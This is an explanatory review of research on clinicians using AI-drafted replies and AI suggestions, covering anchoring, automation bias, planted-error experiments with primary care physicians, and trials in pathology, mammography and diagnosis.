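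## AI-drafted replies to cancer patients compared with replies written alone

The Irvine studies could not show what clinicians would have written without a draft. In *The effect of using a large language model* (2024), Chen, Guevara and colleagues had the same doctors answer patients' messages with and without an AI draft. They ran the experiment in 2023 at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, part of Mass General Brigham. It was an early direct test of whether people who edit an AI draft adopt its content.

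### Three replies to each question

The researchers used GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, to generate 100 scenarios about cancer patients, each with a question about a symptom. An oncologist on the team edited them to make them realistic. GPT-4 also drafted a reply to each question.

Six radiation oncologists then handled 26 messages each. They first replied as they normally would, then edited GPT-4's drafts until the text was clinically acceptable to send. Of the 100 messages, 56 went to two physicians each and 44 went to one, which makes 156 cases. Each case has a reply the physician wrote alone, GPT-4's draft and the physician's edited version of that draft.

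Two other doctors labelled the content of the replies using ten categories, such as whether a reply told the patient to come in. Both labelled 50 of the replies and agreed well, and one doctor labelled the rest.

Replies that clinicians wrote alone averaged 34 words, AI drafts 169 and edited replies 160. Compared with the replies written alone, the drafts less often included advice to come in for an examination, urgently or otherwise, or a description of what the clinician would do next. They more often included a long explanation of the problem, ways for patients to manage it themselves, and a contingency plan (what to do if things get worse).

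After the physicians edited the AI drafts, the overall mix of content in the replies was not detectably different from that in the drafts (p = 0.81), but it was very different from that in the replies the physicians had written alone (p < 0.0001).

In a hypothetical case, a man in his fourth week of radiotherapy to the throat writes that he can hardly swallow water. His doctor, writing alone, might reply, "Please come in this afternoon so we can check you." An AI draft might explain why radiation makes the throat sore, recommend cool drinks and soft food, and tell him to call if he can't keep fluids down. If the doctor edits that draft only lightly, the man gets a kinder and more informative reply, but he may stay at home instead of being checked that day.

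### How safe the drafts were

According to Harvard Medical School's summary of the experiment, *Responding to patient messages using LLMs*, 58% of the drafts were safe and usable without edits, while 7.7% posed a safety risk if sent unedited. The 7.7% represents 12 of the physicians' 156 assessments, 11 citing a risk of severe harm and one a risk of death. Because 56 drafts had two assessments each, this is not exactly the share of drafts that were dangerous.

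Chen and colleagues found that most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the problem was or failed to make the urgency clear. Errors of medical knowledge were less common. Urgency was also one of the points on which the drafts differed most from the replies physicians wrote alone.

### Why the researchers suspected anchoring

Chen and colleagues reasoned that if physicians used a draft only to express their own assessment in better words, their advice should stay the same, but if they adopted the model's assessment, their advice should move towards the draft. The advice did move towards the draft, and the researchers took this as a sign of automation bias and anchoring.

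The researchers also measured how closely two physicians answering the same message agreed on what to include. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Kappa averaged 0.10 for replies written alone and 0.52 for edited AI drafts.

The experiment compares AI-drafted replies that physicians edited with replies written without a draft, and the physicians had answered each message themselves before they edited. If answering first did not keep their edited replies close to their original advice, a busy doctor who sees the draft first may well be easier to influence.

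The evidence that the physicians changed their minds is weaker. Their instructions were to make the drafts acceptable, which is a lower standard than making them match what they would have advised on their own. If 58% of the drafts were already acceptable, physicians could follow the instructions by leaving most of them unchanged, and the edited replies would resemble the drafts even if nobody's judgment had changed.

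The rise in agreement has a similar weakness. Two doctors who start from the same text will agree on whatever neither of them deletes. Replies written alone were only 34 words each, so two doctors with the same views may have made different points, and the low kappa for these replies may exaggerate how much the doctors disagreed.

The statistical test also compared totals for each type of reply, which would not change if one doctor added "come in today" to a draft and another deleted it from a different draft. The test found no significant difference (p = 0.81), but this does not prove that the edited replies and drafts were the same.

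"Anchoring" is an awkward name for the effect because the physicians wrote their own answers before they saw the drafts. A physician anchored on their own answer would have edited the draft back towards it. "Automation bias" may not fit perfectly either, because the researchers did not tell the physicians where the messages came from. If those messages included the drafts, the physicians may not have known that they were trusting a machine.

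### Advice that doctors had no time to write

Perhaps the physicians kept the extra advice because they thought it was good and would have written it themselves with more time. Chen and colleagues partly agree, saying that drafts could make replies more informative and consistent while reducing physicians' workload. Physicians reported that the draft made them more efficient in 77% of cases.

A later experiment supports this explanation. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, a second edited a draft by GPT-4o (a successor to GPT-4), and a third told the model what to change. Other surgeons in the group then rated the answers without knowing which method produced them.

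The raters judged the edited answers more accurate, more complete and less harmful than the answers written from scratch. Fourteen of the answers from scratch received a harmful rating, compared with seven of the directly edited ones. The answers from scratch were also shorter, at about 90 characters compared with 335. One surgeon described worrying while writing, "Am I forgetting something?" Longer answers tend to look more complete, and no patients rated the answers, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that following a draft makes replies worse.

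Lack of time doesn't explain everything, though. For *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) at Dartmouth paid experienced clinicians to write ideal replies to real patient messages, with a list of themes to guide them and without the usual time pressure. Those replies averaged 53 words, compared with 55 for a separate set that clinicians had actually sent through the hospital's portal. The ideal replies tended to contain more empathy and contingency planning, so clinicians do seem to add some of this material when they have time. But some of the clinicians thought that contingency plans burden patients more than they help. If they leave one in an AI draft, they are sending advice they would have chosen to omit.

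Lack of time also doesn't explain why a clinician would leave out an instruction to come in, since "Please come in today" is only four words long. If the edited replies followed the drafts on this point, as their overall content suggests, the drafts made replies less direct as well as longer.

### Advice that was easier to leave in

The other explanation is that changing a draft takes effort, so doctors leave text they would not have written themselves. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, a draft told patients they could wash their hair one week after surgery. The surgeon who reviewed it would have said two weeks, but left it because it was "not completely wrong".

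That surgeon still thought two weeks was right, so the draft had not changed his judgment, but the patient would have read one week. The surgeons edited only 34 of the 144 drafts (23.6%) they could change directly, and several admitted to leaving small disagreements uncorrected.

The surgeons saved time mainly when they left the AI's draft unchanged. Writing a reply from scratch took them an average of 52 seconds, and replying with a draft they edited took 50. Replying with an unchanged draft took about 21 seconds, a figure calculated from the published averages.

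But across both editing methods, the researchers counted more deletions (63) than additions (43) or corrections (27), and surgeons who strongly disagreed with a draft often erased it and started again. The effort of editing probably better explains why surgeons leave in text they mildly disagree with than why they would leave in a dangerous instruction.

One surgeon described something closer to anchoring, saying that the answers "can manipulate our thinking", but this is one person's impression. To test it, researchers could ask doctors how soon the patient needs to be seen, both before they see the draft and after they edit it. If the answer changes, the draft has changed the doctor's judgment as well as the message, and it could affect what the doctor does at the next appointment.

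Chen and colleagues' results are good evidence that a draft can largely determine what a reply contains, but only suggestive evidence that it changes what the doctor thinks, because the study did not separate the two effects.

### When clinicians can ignore the draft

The physicians in the Boston experiment had to edit every draft. In practice, the software shows clinicians a draft and lets them start from it or from a blank reply. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, announced its pilot of this feature in April 2023. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*, a statement by the American Society of Nephrology, many US health systems have since introduced it widely.

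Early users mostly started from a blank reply instead of an AI draft. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024) studied 162 clinicians at Stanford in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*. The clinicians used an average of 20% of the drafts, according to HealthDay's *AI-Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages Are Feasible, Usable* (2024). The time they spent reading and replying did not change.

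Newer results were similar. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), Soumik Mandal and colleagues at New York University (NYU) analysed how 75 health professionals used drafts from October 2023 to August 2024. The professionals started with the draft 19.4% of the time. Use rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital improved the instructions it gave the model. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* gives a median response time of 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without. Clinicians chose when to use a draft, so they may have used drafts for easier messages.

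*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of drafted replies, only seven of them in working record systems. It reports average use of no more than 20%, although one of the pilots it lists reached 35.8% in a follow-up period that included nurses. In that pilot, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also reports that use was low in live pilots and that drafts nearly always needed editing before they were sent.

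*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher use at a Dutch university hospital. Doctors started with the draft for 58% of 919 replies, but in more than half of those, the final message matched the draft by less than 10% on a measure of shared words. Only about a quarter of all replies matched the draft more closely than that.

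| What doctors did (Dutch hospital) | Replies | Median share of the draft's words in the final reply |
|---|---|---|
| Started with a blank reply | 390 | 16% |
| Started with the draft, under 10% match | 302 | 58% |
| Started with the draft, 10% match or more | 227 | 86% |

The middle row can combine a low match with a share of 58% because words in the final message that were not in the draft lower the match but don't affect the share. Even the 16% for blank replies includes common words that any two messages would contain.

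Cancer doctors at the hospital were among the least interested in the drafts. They started with the draft for 15 of 70 replies, and in about eight, the reply they sent matched the draft by at least 10%. The numbers are small, but these doctors were the most like those in the Boston experiment, and their choices suggest that the Boston doctors would often have ignored GPT-4's drafts if allowed to.

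The effect is probably smaller in practice because clinicians can refuse drafts and use only those they already agree with. Most of the live studies cannot separate this agreement from influence, because clinicians chose which replies to write with a draft and which to write without one.

In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 52 volunteer physicians at the University of California, San Diego, to receive drafts immediately or three weeks later, and compared both groups with 70 colleagues who never received them. They counted all replies, whether or not the physician had used the draft. Access to drafts made replies 17.9% longer and increased the time spent reading each message by 21.8%, but did not significantly change the time spent replying.

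Drafts change replies in real use, at least in length. The examples Tai-Seale and colleagues printed suggest that physicians kept the friendly parts and rewrote the medical ones. One draft told a patient with elbow pain that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The physician kept its opening sentence about the patient's knee, then wrote that X-rays would probably show little without an injury and that an examination should come first. In another example, the physician kept the good wishes for a trip to Thailand but replaced an offer to prescribe a new dose with a question about its side effects. The researchers picked these examples, so we can't tell from them how often physicians overrule a draft.

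Clinicians who choose a blank reply may also have read the draft first. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* quotes the NYU researchers' estimate that reading a draft adds 135% to the time of reading the patient's message alone. The low overlap between the Dutch blank replies and the drafts suggests that doctors rarely retyped a draft they had rejected, but they could still have taken an idea from it, which a count of shared words would miss.

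### What clinicians write when there is no draft

The Dartmouth study best shows how much an AI draft differs from a clinician's own reply. Seegmiller and colleagues used 146,000 conversations from 2020 to 2024, made up of patients' messages and the replies clinicians wrote. They trained models on about 144,000 of these and took their test cases from the remaining 2,000 or so. The hospital does not allow their models to answer live messages, although Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) calls the research a study of a portal that uses AI to draft replies.

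A program compared AI drafts with clinicians' replies and estimated how much a clinician would have to change to turn one into the other. No clinician in the study edited a draft, so it provides little evidence about whether clinicians accept or reject drafts. It does measure how often they would have agreed with a draft by coincidence.

Drafts from the best commercial model in the test had little in common with the replies clinicians wrote themselves. The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a prompt that described the themes of a good reply. On average, only 20% of its draft matched something in the clinician's reply, and the draft covered 43% of what the clinician had written. To turn the draft into their own reply, a clinician would have to delete four-fifths of it and add more than half of their message. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, told Dartmouth that editing 75% of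 a message may take more time and energy than writing it from scratch.

The researchers combined the two percentages into a score, which they interpret as the share of editing that a draft would save. Gemini's draft would save 26%, and another clinician's reply would save 24%. By this measure, the model's draft was about as close to a clinician's reply as a colleague's would be. That fits the low agreement between the Boston oncologists when they wrote alone. It also means that a clinician who sends a draft mostly unchanged is usually sending something different from what they would have written, although they may be happy with it.

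The largest differences were in the kind of content. These figures are averages for three small models with minimal instructions:

| Share of replies that contain | Clinicians | AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% |
| A medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| A treatment plan | 19% | 82% |

Clinicians tend to ask questions when they don't know enough, but these models tended to give an explanation and a plan. In Dartmouth's example, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug asked about constant nausea. The AI reply suggested that the medication might require a change in diet, but the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A doctor who started from the AI reply would have to notice the missing question, even if every sentence in the reply was reasonable. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, an analysis of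 drafted replies in primary care, also found weaknesses in how drafts asked follow-up questions.

Training can reduce this problem. When Seegmiller and colleagues trained the small models on examples built around the themes, the share of drafts with questions about symptoms rose to 29%.

### Better drafts since GPT-4

The safety figures from the Boston experiment describe GPT-4, a long-superseded model that hospitals have little reason to use now. Newer models have improved the drafts. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026) compared three drafts for each of 51 real messages to cancer doctors at the Mayo Clinic. One draft came from Epic's built-in tool. The other two came from the clinic's own systems, which searched the patient's records and then used GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, to write the reply.

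Six clinicians rated the drafts without knowing their source. They judged that about 70% of the drafts from the clinic's systems needed no editing, compared with about 28% of Epic's. The clinic's drafts improved on Epic's most in completeness and empathy, and less in correctness. Some of the improvement may come from better access to records rather than better models. Epic's 28% is well below GPT-4's 58% in Boston, probably in part because Cao and colleagues chose real messages that needed clinical judgment.

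A draft that draws on the patient's own record should give doctors fewer reasons to choose a blank reply. If they start using most drafts and leave 70% of them unedited, much more of the AI's advice will reach patients, and more of it will be good. Small disagreements like the one about hair washing will also pass through review. Reviewers may not agree on which drafts need correcting, since the six clinicians agreed less about correctness than about any other quality they rated, with an average kappa of 0.25.

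## Planted errors in drafted replies to primary care patients

If software drafts most replies and most of the drafts are good, it matters a lot whether the doctor notices the occasional bad one. Ordinary use of the software isn't enough to find out. In the UC Davis pilot, for example, the physicians who reviewed the drafts also reported the errors, so errors they overlooked weren't counted.

Researchers can plant errors in drafts so that they know where each error is and what the text should say, and can give every reviewer the same error. But they see only the reply that the reviewer sends, so if an error remains, they can't always tell whether the reviewer missed it or thought it too minor to fix.

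Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. They recruited 20 practising primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington. Each physician reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 messages from invented patients, edited the replies as needed and "sent" them. Four of the drafts contained an error.

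### The four faulty drafts

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors. Two were false statements and two were harmful omissions.

| Error in the draft | Type | What a physician needed to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| A misspelled medicine name | False statement | The correct name |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | False statement | Knowledge of the current advice |
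| No recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot | Omission | Their own reading of the symptoms |
| Advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis | Omission | Their own reading of the symptoms |

In diabetic ketoacidosis, a severe lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. The child needs emergency treatment, but early symptoms such as vomiting and stomach pain are easy to mistake for a stomach bug. General advice about stomach viruses can be accurate, so a physician who checked that draft sentence by sentence might have found nothing to correct, even though it addressed the wrong illness.

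Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the experiment for clinicians, the average physician missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts. Only one physician corrected all four drafts.

In this experiment, physicians missed false statements almost as often as omissions, although *For the record* notes that omissions may be particularly hard to catch. But with two errors of each type and 20 physicians, only a very large difference would have been clear.

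### Edited, but still wrong

For each faulty draft, seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent the text without changing a word. If at least 13 physicians missed an error, then at least four of them edited the draft and still left the error in.

The ketoacidosis draft allows a closer estimate, because exactly five physicians caught the problem:

| What physicians did with the ketoacidosis draft | If 7 left it unedited | If 9 left it unedited |
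|---|---|---|
| Sent it unedited | 7 | 9 |
| Edited it but left the mistake | 8 | 6 |
| Caught the mistake | 5 | 5 |

In either case, more than half of the physicians who edited this draft still sent the wrong advice. A hospital that treated edits as proof of review would have counted all of these physicians as having checked the draft.

The edits doctors usually make help explain this. The eye surgeons in Sharma and colleagues' study mostly removed unnecessary detail or added something useful. A doctor can make such edits well without considering whether the draft has the right diagnosis.

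The same surgeons did catch some clear mistakes. One draft said that no needle goes into the eye during cataract surgery, and a surgeon corrected it to say that needles are used for some steps. Another surgeon objected to advice to fast for six hours, which suits general anaesthesia but not the local anaesthesia normally used for cataract surgery. All nine surgeons performed at least ten cataract operations a week, so they knew the subject of every draft well, whereas primary care physicians have to review drafts about vaccines, blood clots and sick children in one sitting.

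### What the physicians thought of the drafts

After the task, most of the physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful (95%) and trustworthy (90%), reduced their mental workload (80%), were safe to use (75%), showed empathy (75%) and were accurate (70%).

Fifteen physicians (75%) considered the drafts safe. Only one physician in the study caught every error, so at least 14 of those 15 had just sent a patient a faulty reply.

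The physicians' answers are more reasonable than they seem, because the survey asked about the drafts in general, and 14 of the 18 had no planted error. At least four physicians called the drafts trustworthy without agreeing that they were accurate, so "trustworthy" may have meant something like "a good place to start". The survey also can't show whether trust caused physicians to miss errors, because only two didn't call the drafts trustworthy, too few to compare with the rest.

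Biro and colleagues think people become more complacent as a system becomes more reliable, so a run of sound drafts may have made the physicians less watchful before a faulty one appeared. They also suggest functional fixedness as an explanation, in which a plausible answer stops a person from thinking of alternatives. A brief from AHRQ, the US government agency for research on healthcare quality, adds that hospitals often introduce AI to reduce mental effort, and that clinicians may have to review its output less carefully to get that benefit.

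These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them. To test for complacency, researchers could give the same faulty draft to one group near the start and to another after a long run of good drafts. If complacency is the cause, the second group should miss the error more often.

### What a group without drafts would have shown

The experiment had no group of physicians who answered the messages without drafts, so it measures how often reviewers miss errors but can't show how many of the bad replies were due to the drafts.

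In the ketoacidosis case, 15 of the 20 physicians (75%) answered the child's message with the draft's mistaken advice, which blamed a stomach virus. The draft's effect can't be determined from that figure alone, because some physicians might have made the same mistake without it. If six of 20 similar physicians had done so when answering from scratch, the draft would account for a rise of 45 percentage points, from 30% to 75%. If 14 had, it would account for only five points.

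The lack of a comparison group matters less for the misspelled medicine, because hardly any physician would have made the same typing error without the draft. The vaccination advice is harder to judge, because a physician who hadn't kept up with the guidance might have given the same outdated answer anyway.

A no-draft group would also have shown whether the 14 other drafts helped. A sound draft might remind a physician of a warning sign or a side effect, but the experiment did not measure that benefit. Sharma and colleagues included answers written from scratch, and the result favoured the drafts, but those drafts contained only the AI's own mistakes.

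Whether drafts make replies safer overall depends partly on how many errors there are to miss:

Share of replies sent with a draft's error = share of drafts with an error × share of those errors that reviewers miss

In Biro's experiment, 22% of drafts contained planted errors and reviewers missed two thirds of them, so about 15% of replies still had an error. In the Boston experiment with cancer messages, physicians judged the draft unsafe to send unedited in 7.7% of their assessments. If reviewers also missed two thirds of those errors, about 5% of replies would go out with a dangerous error. A hospital would need to compare that figure with the share of replies that are dangerous when its doctors write without help.

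### How far the results apply to a real clinic

With only 20 physicians, the miss rates are imprecise. For the ketoacidosis draft, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 89%. Even 53% is high, so the small sample doesn't undermine the finding that physicians often miss such errors. But it is too small to rank the four errors by difficulty, and four examples can't represent all the ways a draft can go wrong.

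The patients were also invented. A doctor who has treated a child for years may remember a family history of diabetes, or notice that a parent's message is out of character. But the volunteers knew that researchers would examine their replies, which may have made them more careful than they would be at the end of a long day. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

The volunteers also had to review a draft for every message. In live use, clinicians often start with a blank reply instead, and they may avoid many of the worst drafts that way. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), which used an AI system to look for errors, found an average of 0.69 errors per draft overall but 0.27 in the drafts that clinicians used. However, it also counted a lack of empathy and messages that were too short as errors. Clinicians may have rejected some drafts for their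 tone or length and avoided the medical errors in them by luck.

The researchers chose the 22% error rate. Errors as serious as a missed ketoacidosis are probably much rarer in practice, so fewer patients would receive a dangerous reply. But if Biro and colleagues are right about complacency, reviewers would miss a larger share of them, because they would see many more good drafts between bad ones. The two-thirds figure could therefore be too low for a system that is usually right.

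### Tests with hospital summaries and larger groups

Two later trials varied this design by planting errors in AI diagnostic recommendations, which physicians consulted while working through written cases. Neither trial asked physicians to edit and sign a draft. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* had 72 physicians, more than three times as many as Biro's experiment. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared physicians who received faulty recommendations with others who received correct ones.

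*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) is a closely comparable study of clinical notes. It covers the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during a hospital stay. For each of 100 stays at New York University's hospitals, the researchers took the summary the patient's doctors had written and generated another with a tool based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ten residents, who did not know which were which, had ten minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to improve each summary. Senior hospital doctors then compared the edited versions, also without knowing their origin.

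The senior doctors found the edited AI summaries more complete but slightly less accurate. In 52 of 200 comparisons, they found fewer false statements in the summary that began as a doctor's text. They found fewer in the AI-based version in 19 and saw no difference in 129. Most of the 52 differences were slight, and the senior doctors attributed many of the AI's false statements to awkward wording or events in the wrong order.

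William Small, the lead author, warned in Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* that AI can convince clinicians that its output is correct. He may be right, but the residents did not know which summaries came from AI, so if they trusted those summaries too much, the polished writing is a more likely reason than trust in AI. The AI summaries may also have contained more errors before editing. Small and colleagues compared the summaries only after editing, so they could not calculate what share of the errors the residents had caught, as they could have with planted errors.

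A more recent trial did compare the errors in AI drafts with those in the final documents. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, reports that researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to have their discharge papers prepared either from standard templates or from drafts by an AI model. The analysis covered 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. Nobody planted errors, but the model made enough of its own to show a pattern:

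| Error in the AI drafts | Number | Corrected by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 (82%) |
| Abbreviation expanded into the wrong words | 22 | 6 (27%) |

These doctors were good at removing invented material but often missed wrong expansions of shorthand. An unsupported claim may stand out to a doctor who has just seen the child. A wrong expansion can look like an improvement because it replaces shorthand with a proper medical phrase. The same kind of mistake probably turned "PE" from physical examination into pulmonary embolism in the record of Hirschtick's patient.

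Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. Unless the 16 uncorrected abbreviations were all in the other ten, some doctors again edited a document and left an error in it. Overall, doctors missed 20 of the 44 errors, a lower rate than in Biro's experiment, but the errors were too different for the comparison to show much about which group reviewed more carefully.

None of the 117 final records contained a discrepancy rated in the trial as seriously consequential. That is reassuring about these drafts, but 58 AI-assisted records is a small sample for detecting rare harm. Even if one AI-assisted record in 20 had a serious error, a sample of 58 would contain no serious errors about 5% of the time.

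## Wrong AI suggestions in pathology and diagnosis

In the planted-error experiment with patient messages, nobody knew what the physicians would have advised without a draft. In trials of explicit AI advice, the software offers a number or a diagnosis, and researchers compare the answers clinicians give with and without it. They can therefore observe changes of judgment that they would have to infer from edited notes.

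### Counting tumour cells by eye

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. Laboratories need this figure before they run genetic tests on a tumour. If a sample has too few tumour cells, the test can miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment. An exact count takes too long for routine work, so pathologists judge by eye, and they often disagree.

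Each expert first assessed 20 images alone. Two weeks later, they assessed the same images again with an AI model's prediction on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working model that was very accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many of the others.

The experts gave only percentages, and the researchers then checked whether each estimate was above or below 25%, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, the expert's estimate had crossed that threshold to the same side as the AI's. This corrected a mistake in 29 of them, but in the other 38 the expert had been right without the AI and was now wrong. Rosbach and colleagues count those 38, about 7% of all assisted assessments, as automation bias.

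Yet the experts' estimates became more accurate on average. Without the countdown, their mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone to 11.7 with the AI. With the countdown, it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. The two results are compatible because most improvements don't affect the decision. If the true figure is 45%, an expert who moves from 65% to 55% is much closer, but both estimates correctly indicate that the sample is suitable for sequencing. But if the true figure is 22%, a move from 23% to 27% is small and makes an unsuitable sample look suitable.

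The 7% could understate or overstate how easily the AI misled people. It is a share of all 560 assessments, including those where this kind of error was impossible because the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. The rate must have been higher among the remaining assessments. But people who estimate by eye rarely give the same figure twice, so some experts would have crossed the threshold on a second attempt without any AI. Rosbach and colleagues did not include a second unaided round, which would have shown how many.

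### How much weight the AI's number got

In a separate analysis of anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues estimated how much the expert's earlier figure and the AI's prediction each contributed to the assisted estimate. Leaving out a constant, the result was:

Assisted estimate ≈ 0.55 × expert's earlier estimate + 0.44 × AI prediction

By this formula, an expert who first estimated 20% and then saw a prediction of 40% would move to about 29%, crossing the threshold.

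Time pressure increased the weight experts gave the AI from 0.41 to 0.48 and reduced the weight they gave their own estimates from 0.57 to 0.50. There were 19 harmful crossings with the countdown and 19 without. The average error in those cases grew from 19 to 28 percentage points under time pressure, but that could be chance because there were few cases and the errors varied so much. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

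Whether a weight of 0.44 is a bias is debatable. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that giving independent, well-meant advice about half the weight is generally rational, and that people usually give it only about 30%. Their better evidence for a bias is that experts also moved, though less far, towards predictions that were worse than their own earlier estimates, but nobody had told them which predictions were worse.

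The formula probably also overstates the AI's influence. An expert whose earlier estimate was far too low would tend to come closer to the truth on a second look, and therefore closer to any reasonably good prediction, even one they had never seen.

### Physicians who had been on the course

Hospitals might hope to prevent such errors by teaching staff how AI goes wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received a version in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

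Three doctors who did not know which group each physician was in marked each answer on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians given sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given some flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

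Those averages cover all six cases, but only three had flawed advice. If the errors did no harm in the other three, the loss in the three with flawed advice was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

However, the trial had no group without AI, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice. Only the harm is evidence that the AI misled anyone. In the invented example of the woman with chest tightness, a trial like this one would measure the 42-point gap between right and wrong drafts, although 18 of those points are the missing benefit of a good draft. The trial also can't show whether the course helped, since every participant had taken it.

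A mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) has the same limitation. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that 27 radiologists saw ratings they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced readers were right for 45.5% of mammograms when the rating was wrong and 82.3% when it was correct. Inexperienced readers were right for 19.8% and 79.7%, respectively. The first ten ratings were all correct, to make the product look credible, so the readers had some reason to trust it.

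*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) compared how radiologists read mammograms with and without AI. The test set had 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI missed a cancer and 14 in which it raised a false alarm. When the AI missed a cancer, the median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. A draft record that leaves out a symptom might affect its reader in the same way, though nobody in this study read a draft.

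### When following the AI pays

A clinician who follows wrong advice hasn't necessarily reasoned badly. If software is right more often than the clinician, deferring to it is sensible, and it will sometimes lead to an error that the clinician would not have made alone. What matters for total accuracy is the balance between two kinds of change:

Change in correct answers = wrong answers corrected − right answers spoiled

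In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw an AI system's answer and the sources it cited, and could change their own. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, so their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

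The published counts also show how other ways of using the AI would have turned out:

| What physicians do with the AI's answer | Correct answers out of 736 |
|---|---|
| Ignore it | 521 (70.8%) |
| Decide case by case, as they did | 608 (82.6%) |
| Always adopt it | 644 (87.5%) |
| Adopt it only when it is right | 692 (94.0%) |

The physicians would have scored higher if they had copied the AI every time. They kept 31 of the 48 right answers that the AI contradicted, but they also rejected the AI's answer in 61 of the 171 cases where it would have corrected their mistake. The counts also imply that the AI had answered correctly in six of the 23 cases where physicians changed a right answer to a wrong one, so physicians sometimes abandon a right answer without any bad advice.

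Other trials also show that physicians can lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with access to an AI model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), which used endocrinology cases, physicians rarely switched from a right to a wrong diagnosis when the AI erred, but they sometimes did not adopt its correct suggestions.

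The same habits can lower accuracy when the AI is poor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor working alone gets 80 of 100 cases right, and accepts and resists AI advice at the rates in Chanda's experiment. If the AI is right in 15 of the 20 cases the doctor gets wrong, and wrong in 5 of the 80 the doctor gets right, it scores 90 alone and the doctor using it scores about 88. If the AI is right in only 5 of those 20 cases and wrong in 20 of the 80, it scores 65 alone and the doctor using it scores about 76, which is worse than working without AI.

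Trials of wrong advice are usually designed to resemble the second situation. Researchers put errors into half of the recommendations for one group in the Pakistani trial, and the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms. Such trials need many errors to measure how people respond to them, but they are little help in judging whether an AI that errs once in 50 cases does more good than harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a crossover trial in which eight pathologists were right in 83.2% of readings alone and 91.7% with an AI built for the task.

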